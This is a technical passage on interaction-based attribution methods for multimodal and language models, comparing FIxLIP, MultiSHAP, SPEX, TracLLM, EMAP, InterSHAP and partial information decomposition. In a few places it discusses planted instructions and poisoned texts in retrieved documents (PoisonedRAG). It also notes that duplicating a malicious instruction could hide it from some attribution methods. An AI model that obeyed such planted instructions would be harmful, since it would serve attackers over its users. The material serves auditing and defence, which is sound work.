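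Generated replacements do not fully solve the problem of unnatural inputs either. The edited image and the edited text may each look realistic, but the method also pairs each one with the unedited version of the other, so an X-ray edited to look healthy may appear beside a report that describes a disease. Delaunay objects more generally to explaining one opaque model with another, since the generator can add biases. He prefers deletion because anyone can see what it did. The method is also slow, taking 45 to 71 seconds per explanation on one graphics processor.

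The search can also hide a synergy, because it may edit both inputs but does not have to. For the moldy dish, replacing the photograph with one of fresh food is enough to change the answer, so the search could return the original question as the "edited" one. The two cells with the original photograph would then both score 0.90. If the edited photograph has the same effect as the earlier mask, the two cells with it would both score 0.10. In probabilities, the photograph's effect is 0.80, the question's effect is zero and the interaction is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0. The auditor would conclude that the photograph alone was responsible. Requiring a real change to each source before calculating the four scores would prevent this.

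## Finding the image regions, words and documents that act together

Knowing that the photograph and the question interact does not tell an auditor which part of the photograph matters, or which words. To find out, the auditor has to divide each source into smaller inputs, and the number of pairs then grows very quickly. One version of CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well an image matches a caption, divides the image into 196 patches. A caption of 30 tokens brings the total to 226 inputs, which form

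$$\frac{226 \times 225}{2} = 25{,}425$$

pairs and almost 1.9 million groups of three. Testing each pair just once, with every other input present, takes 25,652 scores: one for the full input, 226 with one input masked and 25,425 with two masked. As Delaunay's three-word rule showed, a single context can also miss an interaction completely, so even this may not be enough.

### Fitting every pair at once

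*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, which estimates all the pairs together from one set of random masks. It is designed for CLIP and similar models, in which one network encodes the image as a list of numbers, another encodes the caption as a list of the same length, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists.

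FIxLIP first masks the image and the caption at random, keeping each patch and each token with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.5, every subset of patches and tokens is equally likely, but a caption that has lost half its words may no longer make sense. If *p* is 0.7, about 158 of the 226 patches and tokens remain on average, so the masked versions look more like real images and captions.

After scoring the masked versions, FIxLIP uses least squares to fit a constant, one term per input and one term per pair of inputs to the scores. With *p* = 0.5, this is the regression that defines the faithful Banzhaf index. Other values of *p* give a weighted version that puts more weight on larger or smaller sets of inputs.

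The fit has 25,652 unknown terms, so it needs at least that many scores. FIxLIP reduces the computation by masking images and captions separately and then pairing every masked image with every masked caption. The experiments used 1,024 masked images and 2,048 masked captions, which gave 2,097,152 scores from only 3,072 encodings. Baniecki and colleagues report that this makes running the encoders over 20 times faster and the whole procedure, including sampling and fitting, about five times faster.

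These figures compare the time taken to obtain a given number of scores, but crossed scores can contain less information than independent ones because each masked image appears in thousands of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that crossing introduces no bias into the estimate of the fitting error, and they prove an upper limit on the variance of that estimate. In the example above, the limit guarantees only that the two million scores are as good as about 683 independent ones, although they could be much better. The same 3,072 encodings could provide 1,536 independent scores, so the evidence in favor of crossing comes from the experiments rather than from this guarantee.

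Crossing also needs separate image and text encoders to save computation. Many chatbots that accept images process image and text tokens together, so each combination of masks needs its own run.

### Why image-text similarity always involves interaction

Cosine similarity is a product of two encodings. Write *u* and *w* for the encodings of the image and the caption, scaled to length 1, and *u*₀ and *w*₀ for their masked versions. The second difference is then

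$$u \cdot w - u \cdot w_0 - u_0 \cdot w + u_0 \cdot w_0 = (u - u_0) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

The interaction is zero only if masking leaves one of the encodings unchanged or moves the two in exactly perpendicular directions. So almost any image and caption will interact, even though the two networks never exchange information. A cross-modal interaction in CLIP's score is therefore unsurprising, and it isn't evidence that the model reasons about the image and caption together. Knowing which patches interact with which words is much more useful.

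In one example, the word "doll" in a caption interacted most strongly with an image patch showing the word "dollar". The overall similarity score would not have revealed this. A heatmap might have highlighted the patch but would not have connected it with "doll".

### Results against first-order methods

Baniecki and colleagues compared FIxLIP with other methods on 1,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from MS COCO. They used each explanation to predict which inputs to keep to get the highest and lowest similarity, then checked those predictions on the model. FIxLIP did better than GAME and Grad-ECLIP, which score inputs individually. It also found inputs whose removal raised the similarity, which the gradient-based methods missed. A *p* of 0.7 worked better when up to half of the input was missing, and 0.3 when more was. An auditor who wants to explain the original input would therefore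 usually choose the higher value.

On randomly masked inputs, the similarities predicted by the rival methods had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the actual similarities. FIxLIP did better, but it had an advantage because it is fitted to minimize prediction error on the same kind of masked input.

Another test combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and named between one and four of the objects in the text. A good explanation should show positive interactions between each word and the photograph of the object it names, and negative interactions elsewhere. The table shows the share of total interaction strength that followed this pattern, averaged over 500 inputs. Random explanations would score 0.25.

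| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The first-order methods could hardly have passed this test with four objects, because a single heatmap can show that all four photographs matter but not which photograph goes with which word. The test also assumes that CLIP matched the words to the right photographs, since the model was not built with known reasons to check against.

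XCLIP scores only pairs of one image patch and one word. It had the best result with four objects but did poorly in the MS COCO test. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the poor result to XCLIP leaving out the effects of individual patches and words, as well as pairs of two patches or two words. A method can therefore identify the right pairs and still be bad at predicting what happens when an auditor removes part of the input.

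The Shapley version of FIxLIP cannot use crossed masks, so in roughly the same running time it had only 131,072 scores, one-sixteenth as many as the Banzhaf version. It still did slightly better with four objects. The two versions calculate different indices, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crossing the masks.

### MultiSHAP

In *MultiSHAP*, Wang and Wang (2025) estimate the Shapley interaction index for each pair of one image patch and one text token. They draw a random coalition and, for every patch and token that are both missing from it, calculate the second difference from adding them. They then average each pair's results over up to 128 coalitions. The method needs only the model's scores, so it also works on models that process images and text together.

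It is not entirely clear which index the procedure estimates. The published algorithm draws coalitions uniformly and takes a plain average, which would give the Banzhaf index. But the paper also mentions sampling by coalition size, which can give the Shapley index with the right weights.

Wang and Wang tested the method on two question-answering datasets and two sets of captioned photographs. In one case, a model correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a photograph were white. The question had negative interactions with the white dog, which Wang and Wang interpret as the model filtering out misleading evidence. In another, a model answered that a white bottle top in a refrigerator was orange, and the question had strong positive interactions with colorful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator.

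The bottle example gives a plausible reason for a mistake, and someone could test that reason by masking the colorful objects. But Wang and Wang call negative interactions helpful when the answer is right and harmful when it is wrong, so applying these labels requires knowing the correct answer. None of these tests had a planted cause.

They also calculate a synergy ratio, which is the share of total interaction strength that comes from positive interactions. It averaged between 0.515 and 0.558 on the four datasets. Random errors around zero would produce a ratio of about 0.5, so it is hard to know how much these averages reflect the models.

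A comparison of three genetic conditions is more informative because medical knowledge suggests an expected order. The average ratio was 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has very distinctive facial features, 0.59 for Noonan syndrome, and 0.54 for Angelman syndrome, which has the least distinctive features of the three. The ratios follow the expected order, but three conditions are too few to establish a relationship between the ratio and how distinctive the features are.

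The number of model runs MultiSHAP needs grows with the product of the numbers of coalitions, patches and tokens. With 128 coalitions and 49 patches, explaining the answer to a short question took 70 seconds on a laptop. If that question had ten tokens, an image with 196 patches and a document with 500 tokens would need 200 times as many runs, or almost four hours even if each run took no longer. Wang and Wang acknowledge this problem with long texts and high-resolution images. Their method also measures only pairs, so it would not describe an effect that requires two documents and a question.

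### Searching long texts for larger groups

An assistant's prompt can contain instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and earlier messages. If an auditor divides the prompt into 100 passages, there are about 75 million possible groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming sparsity, which means that only a few groups have a large effect.

SPEX describes the model's scores with a Fourier transform, which in this setting is a sum of terms that depend on whether a number is odd or even:

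$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The coefficient *F*(*T*) is added if an even number of the inputs in *T* are present, and subtracted if an odd number are. One can convert these coefficients into the Harsanyi dividends and back, or convert either into any of the earlier indices. Kang and colleagues chose the coefficients because small errors in the scores stay small in them but build up in the dividends.

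The search works a little like a guessing game:

1. SPEX uses a planned pattern of masks that sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins. It can calculate the sum of each bin without knowing what the bin contains. It does this for three different ways of sorting.
2. If a bin has only one large coefficient, SPEX can identify the inputs that belong to it. Reversing the masking of selected inputs changes the sign of the bin's sum if an odd number of them belong to *T*. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair damaged messages, then works out *T* from a series of these signs. For 1,000 inputs, this takes about 50 reversals rather than 1,000.
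3. SPEX subtracts the coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, and the process continues.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, using settings suited to groups of up to about five inputs. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's scores on 10,000 random coalitions. On long inputs, SPEX improved on first-order methods by up to about 20%.

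The most relevant test for joint causes used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. People had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order versions of Faith-Shap and the faithful Banzhaf index. In one case with 128 sentences, the group that SPEX ranked highest consisted of the three marked sentences. The model did not necessarily use the sentences a person would need, but such an exact match would be very unlikely by chance, because there were 341,376 possible groups of three.

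SPEX can also suggest why a model gave a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", had a joint negative effect. This combination of words is typical of the original puzzle, which suggests that the model recognized a familiar problem and missed the change.

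The main disadvantage of SPEX is that it needs many model runs, about 20,000 for 100 inputs and groups of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold by assuming that a large group with a joint effect usually contains smaller groups that also have one. If three passages have a strong joint effect, for example, some pairs of those passages probably do too.

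ProxySPEX scores a random set of coalitions and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about which inputs are present, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Its predictions were roughly 15% to 25% better than those of a first-order linear model. It reduced running time about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for CLIP, which was less than it reduced the number of model runs.

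### When documents complete or duplicate each other

An auditor often needs to know which retrieved documents led to an answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which common methods fail. A user asks whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Scoring each text alone shows little contribution from either, because the answer requires both.

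In the other example, a user asks for the release date of a television season. One text gives the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. Leave-one-out gives each a score near zero, so an auditor would miss a malicious instruction that could produce the answer by itself.

Shapley values give credit in both examples, but averaging over many contexts can dilute it. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest increases that a text produces, such as the top 20%. If either example had just two texts and scores of 0 or 1, each text would get the maximum score of 1. The auditor learns which texts took part, but not whether removing one would prevent the answer.

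TracLLM was also tested on answers with a known cause. The PoisonedRAG attack plants false texts among retrieved documents to make a model give a chosen answer. On one question-answering dataset, TracLLM found 89% of the planted texts.

Estimating Shapley values takes few model runs when there are only a few documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses ten runs per document, or one per coalition if that is fewer. Ten documents therefore take 100 runs. A model with terms for single documents and pairs has 56 unknowns, so those runs could also be used to estimate pair interactions, though the estimates would be sensitive to noise. The paper states that its method assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

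Rules that take less computation can be very inaccurate. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) studied summaries of eight product reviews. Giving each review equal credit differed from the Shapley values by over 150% on average, and dividing credit by relevance differed by over 30%. The paper's own method uses fewer runs by grouping similar documents, which is sensible if they contain the same information. But two nearly identical contracts with different dates might have opposite effects.

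Methods also differ in how they credit duplicates. Shapley values split the credit between exact copies. *MaxShapley* gives more credit to the source that supports a point better, so sources rated 1 and 0.6 get 0.7 and 0.3. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose RISE, which credits a passage only for information that the rest of the context does not provide. They compare this to asking three people for directions. They argue that if two give the same advice, the first should get the credit and the second almost none.

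However, both copies score zero under their own mathematics, since each adds nothing once the other is present. This also contradicts their other result that adding redundant text leaves the original passages' scores unchanged, because adding an exact copy of an important passage reduces that passage's score to zero. An attacker could exploit this by repeating a malicious instruction. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure for leave-one-out in teams of AI agents, where a duplicate does the work of any agent that the test removes.

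Duplicates are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that 19.5% of the questions about long PDFs in their test sample relied on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. Often a sentence repeated a value from a chart. An AI model made the original annotations, and a check by two people suggested that the true rate was about 30%.

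They then masked the marked passage and asked the questions again. When a copy was present, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. After they masked every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. Someone who masked only the marked passage could easily have concluded that the model was not using the document. ContextCite, which fits a first-order linear model, gave the marked passage about a third of the credit that it gave to comparable passages without copies, although all the copies together received about the normal amount.

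Their solution is to find the copies and mask them as a group. An automatic version used a vision-language model to check whether other passages stated the same fact. Masking the passages it found reduced survival from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models, which was 78% of the reduction from masking all the annotated copies. The tests used only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was large in all three models.

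Masking the copies as a group shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but no combination of removals can show which copy the model used. An auditor who wants to know whether the model followed a planted instruction or a legitimate article needs that information. An auditor who wants to prevent the answer may not, because all the copies have to be removed anyway.

### Ranking inputs before looking for pairs

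A common way to save time is to rank the inputs individually and then look for interactions only among the highest-ranked. FIxLIP has an option to keep the top 72 inputs, which reduces the number of pairs from 25,425 to 2,556. Delaunay's audit took the same shortcut. It works when every interacting input also has a noticeable score of its own, which may not be true in an exclusive-or relationship.

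Suppose an assistant reads 20 documents, including an invoice and a supplier record, and decides whether to pay. Matching bank account numbers on the invoice and the record add 0.8 to the probability of payment, and each of the other 18 documents adds 0.01. Both account numbers have recently changed, and an auditor masks a document by replacing it with its older version.

The accounts match only when the invoice and the record both have the new numbers or both have the old ones. As in the cat-and-dog example, these two documents interact strongly, but each has a Shapley value of zero. The other documents have Shapley values of 0.01.

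An auditor who keeps only the top five documents will discard the invoice and the record. The auditor will then search 10 pairs instead of 190 and find no interaction. Estimating those 10 pairs more precisely will not help, because the only pair that interacts is no longer among them.

The outcome depends on how the auditor ranks the documents. Leave-one-out would keep both, since replacing either one lowers the score by 0.8. Under weighted Banzhaf values, each document gets 0.8(2*p* − 1), which is zero when *p* is 0.5 but 0.32 when *p* is 0.7. Ranking by leave-one-out alone doesn't work in general, because it discards duplicates.

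It is safer to keep any input with a large leave-one-out score or a large Shapley value than to rely on one of these scores alone. With two inputs, this rule cannot miss an interaction, because each input's two scores differ by half the interaction and so cannot both be zero. The rule can still fail with three inputs, because if a model gives an answer unless exactly one of the three is present, every leave-one-out score and Shapley value is zero.

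The same risk applies to TracLLM when it searches long contexts. It divides the texts into groups, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring ones and splits the rest until single texts remain. If the invoice and the record start in different groups, averaging only the largest increases keeps negative effects from canceling those increases out. If they start in the same group, the auditor always replaces both together, so the accounts still match and the group appears to have almost no effect.

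SPEX can handle this example because it doesn't rank single inputs first. In its Fourier transform, the invoice and the record have a joint coefficient of 0.4, while each of the other documents has a coefficient of magnitude 0.005. ProxySPEX could have more difficulty because it builds its trees by choosing each question according to how much it improves the prediction, and asking only whether the invoice is present improves nothing. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in simulations with ten random groups of five inputs and no effects from smaller groups.

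Auditors can often avoid ranking inputs. With 20 documents, a model of all single inputs and pairs has only 211 terms, so fitting every pair is practical. For an image and a caption, FIxLIP can instead fit only the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one word. This leaves out interactions within the image or within the caption, but it keeps every cross-modal pair, including those whose members look unimportant.

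### When it is reasonable to assume sparsity

Sparsity is a reasonable assumption when an answer depends on a few facts in a long context, as with HotpotQA, where no question needed more than three sentences. It is less reasonable when an answer depends on many inputs at once, as when a model is asked whether most of 40 reviews are positive. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse.

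Some evidence suggests that small groups are also more reliable. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) cites findings that interactions among many inputs are often less stable and more likely to reflect overfitting, meaning patterns that a model learned from its training examples but that do not hold more generally. This is a good reason to prefer small groups when describing a model's usual behavior, but an auditor explaining one strange answer may be looking for such an unstable pattern.

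ProxySPEX assumes that when a group of inputs has a large interaction, its smaller subgroups tend to have one too. To test this, Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions, removed one input at a time from each, and found that the remaining group was also among the largest in over 80% of cases. An AND of two inputs fits this pattern because its Fourier transform has coefficients of equal size for the pair and for each input alone. An exclusive-or doesn't fit, because it has a coefficient only for the pair.

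This result came from 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images. Butler and colleagues first ran SPEX until it explained over 90% of the variation in the scores, so the sample contained only cases that a sparse model could describe well. Neither task required checking whether two documents agree, which makes the result weak evidence about questions like the one in the payment example.

Random masks can also miss a large group. If an answer requires five passages together, all five are present in only 3% of coalitions when *p* is 0.5, compared with 17% when *p* is 0.7. If it requires ten, all ten are present in about one in 1,000 coalitions when *p* is 0.5. An explanation could then correctly predict the model's behavior on almost every random coalition and still be wrong about the original prompt. An auditor should therefore also test coalitions with only a few inputs missing, and check what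 happens when the group the method found is removed.

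## Measuring how far a model uses its modalities jointly

An auditor sometimes has to judge a whole model instead of one answer. A hospital might ask whether a diagnostic model combines scans with notes, or whether explaining each separately would be enough. Three methods are meant to test this over a dataset. EMAP measures how much accuracy a model loses without its cross-modal interactions, and InterSHAP measures what share of the output comes from them. Partial information decomposition measures how much information about the answer the modalities provide only in combination. Because these quantities differ, a model can score high on one and zero on another.

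### EMAP

In 2020, Hessel and Lee proposed empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP). It replaces a model's scores with those of the closest additive model to test whether the answers get worse.

For a dataset of *N* image-text pairs, EMAP runs the model on every text with every image, including the mismatched ones, which takes *N*² runs. The new score for pair *i* is

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

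The first term is the text's average score over all the images, and the second is the image's average score over all the texts. Both include the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no additive model fits the original scores over all *N*² combinations with lower squared error.

EMAP should lower a model's accuracy on tasks that require combining modalities, and the first tests confirmed that it does. In a synthetic task, the label depended on whether two vectors, one per modality, pointed in broadly the same direction, a relationship that no additive model can capture. A neural network got 99.0% right, and its EMAP version got 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images balanced to make text-only models do poorly, EMAP reduced the accuracy of a model called LXMERT from 70.3% to 40.5%.

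EMAP made almost no difference on six of seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures. For one set of tweets, a model that could learn interactions reached 80.9% accuracy and a linear model reached 76.1%. The better model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed its interactions, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from something else. Many researchers would have credited it to interactions. These were small models by current standards, but that mistake is just as easy to make with large ones.

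However, EMAP can miss a large interaction. Suppose the four scores for the moldy dish come from two photographs (fresh and moldy food) and two questions (describe it and serve it). The moldy photograph has an average score of 0.50, as does the serving question, and the overall average is 0.2875. The EMAP score for the dangerous pair is therefore

$$0.50 + 0.50 - 0.2875 = 0.7125$$

The other three scores are 0.2875 or lower. With a cutoff of 0.5, the additive version makes the same four decisions as the original, so EMAP shows no loss of accuracy even though the interaction is 0.75.

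Additive models can often fit simple rules, even ones that combine modalities. Hessel and Lee note that if each modality has one yes-or-no feature, additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible rules, including AND and OR. The exceptions are exclusive-or and its negation. With three features per modality, they sampled over five million random logical rules, and additive models could not fit any of them perfectly.

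A small drop under EMAP therefore means that interactions changed too few answers to affect accuracy on that dataset. This helps someone choosing between models, but an auditor who wants to explain why a bad answer has a probability of 0.90 still needs to know about the interaction. EMAP also requires correct labels, and a sample of 500 pairs takes 250,000 model runs, which is a lot of computation for a large vision-language model.

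### InterSHAP

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP, which measures the model's output and doesn't need labels. It applies the Shapley interaction index to whole modalities and separates each modality's main effect from its interactions. For two modalities and one input, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{InterSHAP} = \frac{|I|}{|A| + |B| + |I|}$$

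Here *A* is the effect of the first modality when the second is masked, *B* is the effect of the second when the first is masked, and *I* is the interaction. For the moldy dish, *A* and *B* are both 0.05 and *I* is 0.75, so the interaction makes up 88% of the total.

For a whole dataset, the main version of InterSHAP averages *A*, *B* and *I* over all the inputs before taking absolute values, so opposite signs cancel. Suppose both main effects are always 0.3, but the interaction is +0.3 for half of the inputs and −0.3 for the rest. The average interaction is zero, so the model scores 0%, the same as a purely additive model. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this method to keep opposing effects from inflating the score. Their local version, which calculates the share for each input and then averages the shares, would give 33% here. An auditor should report the local version too, since the global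 score can be near zero even when interactions are large on every input.

#### Tests with known answers

The synthetic tests used exclusive-or tasks, with the information arranged in different ways. The table shows results for a neural network that received both modalities together from its first layer. The last column shows how much EMAP reduced the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy scaled here from 0 to 100.

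| Where the information is | InterSHAP, global | InterSHAP, local | Drop under EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one modality | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0 |
| Split between the modalities | 98.0% | 85.8% | 43.5 |
| The same in both modalities | 38.6% | 37.3% | 1.8 |
| Nowhere (random labels) | 57.8% | 40.0% | 0.6 |

The first two rows are the best test of InterSHAP, because the correct answers are close to 0% and 100%. InterSHAP passes, partly because of how it masks modalities and which output it scores. It masks a modality by replacing it with the same modality from other samples and averaging the results, and it scores the probability of the model's predicted class. In the exclusive-or task, that probability stays at 0.5 until both modalities are present, so neither has an effect alone. If Wenderoth and colleagues had scored one fixed class instead, the interaction would have been +0.5 for half of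 the samples and −0.5 for the other half, so the global average would have been zero.

The surprising result in the last row is reasonable because a network trained on random labels can still combine its inputs in arbitrary ways. InterSHAP detects this because it measures behavior, but EMAP doesn't because combining the inputs this way has no effect on accuracy.

InterSHAP was less successful with more modalities. In the task that splits the information across modalities, the score fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues note that their larger tasks needed less joint information and that the networks learned them less well, but they can't rule out a fault in the method. The index probably contributes to the drop. The assistant in the earlier example reveals an address only when three sources are present, so the whole effect is joint. But the index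 gives each source a main effect of −1/6 and each pair an interaction of 1/2, which makes the InterSHAP score 1.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 75%. With four required sources, it would be 67%.

#### Medical results

The measured interactions were small on real medical data. One dataset contained RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells, and the task was to identify the cell type. Interactions made up 1.9% of the output when the network combined the two kinds of data early and 0.4% when it combined them late.

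B-cell progenitors, the rarest type at 1.4% of the data, were an exception to these averages. For them, the two measurements together raised the average probability of the predicted class from 0.007 to 0.529, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of that increase. A laboratory that explained RNA and protein separately because of the 1.9% figure would give a misleading explanation for most of these cells. It would be safer to calculate the score for each class first.

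On 36,212 intensive-care records, the share ranged from 1.2% to 6.8% for predicting a group of diagnoses and from 11.0% to 12.3% for predicting when a patient would die. A higher share isn't necessarily better. On the second task, where the shares were higher, both models had F1 scores below 16, while a model that used only one modality scored 17.8.

#### Using the share as a goal

Some researchers now use InterSHAP to show that a training method works. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) both try to make models learn more synergy, and cite a higher InterSHAP share as part of their evidence.

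The InterSHAP share can't show by itself that a model has learned synergy, because it ignores the sign of the interaction. If either input is enough to raise a score from 0.05 to 0.90, the two main effects are 0.85 and the interaction is −0.85, so InterSHAP is 33%. If a model moved from adding its inputs to treating them as substitutes, its share would rise as if it had learned synergy. Reporting the signed average as well would distinguish the two cases.

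Chen and colleagues also report accuracy on the samples that single-modality predictors get wrong. An additive model can do well on this measure too. If each modality alone raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.475, neither is enough by itself, but together they raise it to 0.90 without any interaction.

### Better prediction without more interaction

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) tested the common assumption that multimodal models predict better because they learn interactions between modalities. Gliomas are brain tumors, and survival varies widely even among patients with the same tumor grade. The study used microscope images of tumor tissue and RNA measurements from 575 patients, 115 of them in the test set.

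The researchers compared four ways of fusing the two modalities. All four received the same kinds of image and RNA embeddings, which earlier networks had produced from the raw data. The C-index is the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will survive longer, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Fusion design | How it combines the embeddings | C-index | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
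| Early fusion | Joins them and passes them through ordinary layers | 0.636 | 4.82% |
| Cross-attention | Lets each modality select information from the other | 0.814 | 3.03% |
| Bilinear | Multiplies image features by RNA features | 0.819 | 3.72% |
| Gated | Chooses how much weight to give each modality | 0.807 | 4.45% |

The C-index rose from 0.64 to 0.82, but interactions stayed at 3% to 5% of the output. Images contributed 37% to 44% and RNA 52% to 60%. Swift and colleagues conclude that the better designs extracted more from each modality and added the results together.

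The paper describes the relationship as inverse, with better models showing less interaction between modalities, but four designs are too few to establish this. The rank correlation was −0.80, but if the four scores were in random order, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur a third of the time. The early-fusion model was also a weak baseline. Its C-index rose to 0.71 in a more careful evaluation, and its InterSHAP score was 1.05% in a separate cross-validation, compared with 4.82% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference between these two InterSHAP scores, which is larger than any difference between the four designs.

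The finding that prediction improved without a large increase in interaction is more secure, but it applies only to what happens after the embeddings are computed. Separate networks had already processed the images and the RNA, and Swift and colleagues acknowledge that training all the networks together might produce more interaction.

#### Why multiplying can look like adding

The low score for the bilinear design is surprising, since multiplication is the standard example of an interaction. Swift and colleagues take the low score as evidence that the models actually add their signals. But as shown earlier, the interaction in a product shrinks as the masks get closer to the real inputs.

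Suppose a model multiplies two features that both average 1, and both equal 1.2 for one patient. If masking replaces a feature with its average, the model's output is 1 with both features masked, 1.2 with either one masked, and 1.44 with neither masked. The main effects are 0.2 each, the interaction is 1.44 − 1.2 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.04, and InterSHAP is 0.04/0.44, or 9%. If both averages were zero, the same product would have no main effects and InterSHAP would be 100%. The 3.72% may therefore reflect how far the features usually were from their averages as much as how the network combined them.

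#### The effect of masking with zeros

The choice of mask changed the results. For the cross-attention model, InterSHAP was 3.03% when the average embedding replaced a missing modality, 3.51% when another patient's embedding replaced it, and 12.13% when zeros replaced it.

Swift and colleagues say the increase occurs because a zero embedding doesn't resemble any real patient's data, and they recommend checking high interaction scores in other studies for the same problem.

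#### An error in the worked example

The paper illustrates its formula with a made-up patient. The risk score is 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the image only, 0.6 with the RNA only and 1.05 with both. The paper attributes 0.425 to the image, 0.6 to the RNA and 0.025 to the interaction, and calculates the interaction's share as 2.4%.

By the paper's own formula, the RNA value should be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.05 - 0.4) = 0.625$$

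The image and RNA values are Shapley values, so each includes half of the interaction, and together they sum to the full score of 1.05. Adding another 0.025 counts half of the interaction twice. Separating the effects, as Wenderoth and colleagues do, gives 0.4 for the image, 0.6 for the RNA and 0.05 for the interaction. The interaction's share is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, twice the published figure.

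It isn't clear whether the same error affects the main results. With the printed formula, a pure interaction would score only 33%, but the researchers report 99.7% for a synthetic exclusive-or test, so their software probably separates the effects correctly. If it doesn't, the true shares would be about twice as large, roughly 6% to 10%, and most of the output would still be additive.

Unlike global InterSHAP, the formula also takes the absolute value for each patient before summing. Positive and negative interactions therefore can't cancel across patients, so the low shares aren't an artifact of averaging.

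#### What the result means for individual patients

Swift and colleagues suggest that additive models are simpler to explain, because an account of the image's contribution holds whatever the RNA shows. This is true of an exactly additive model, but the interacting share varied considerably between patients, with a standard deviation of 4.65 percentage points for early fusion, so a hospital would still need to check it for each patient.

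Patients with above-median interaction scores also survived a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 for the rest. Swift and colleagues advise against treating the score as a new warning sign because it is calculated from a model trained to predict survival, so some correlation is to be expected. The high-scoring patients were also older and more likely to have the most aggressive type of tumor.

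### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, starts from probabilities rather than from a model's scores, as EMAP and InterSHAP do. It uses mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

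Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the two modalities and *Y* the answer. PID divides the information that the modalities together provide about the answer into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Redundant information, *R*, is available from either modality. Unique information, *U*₁ or *U*₂, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information, *S*, is available only from both together. The first modality alone provides *R* + *U*₁, and the second alone provides *R* + *U*₂.

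These are three equations with four unknowns, so PID needs one more definition. A common choice looks at every probability distribution *Q* that preserves the relationship between each modality and the answer but may change how the modalities occur together. It finds the one in which the two modalities jointly reveal the least:

$$S = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(X_1, X_2; Y)$$

Synergy is the information that the real combination provides beyond this minimum.

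#### Exclusive-or and AND

Suppose the two inputs are independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and the answer is their exclusive-or. Knowing one input leaves the answer at 50:50, so neither input provides any information alone, and the redundant information *R* and the unique information *U*₁ and *U*₂ must all be zero. Knowing both inputs determines the answer, which provides 1 bit of information, all of it synergistic.

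For AND, the answer is 1 in a quarter of cases, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. Knowing both inputs removes all of it. Knowing only the first input leaves half a bit on average, because the answer must be 0 when that input is 0 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that input is 1. One input alone therefore provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

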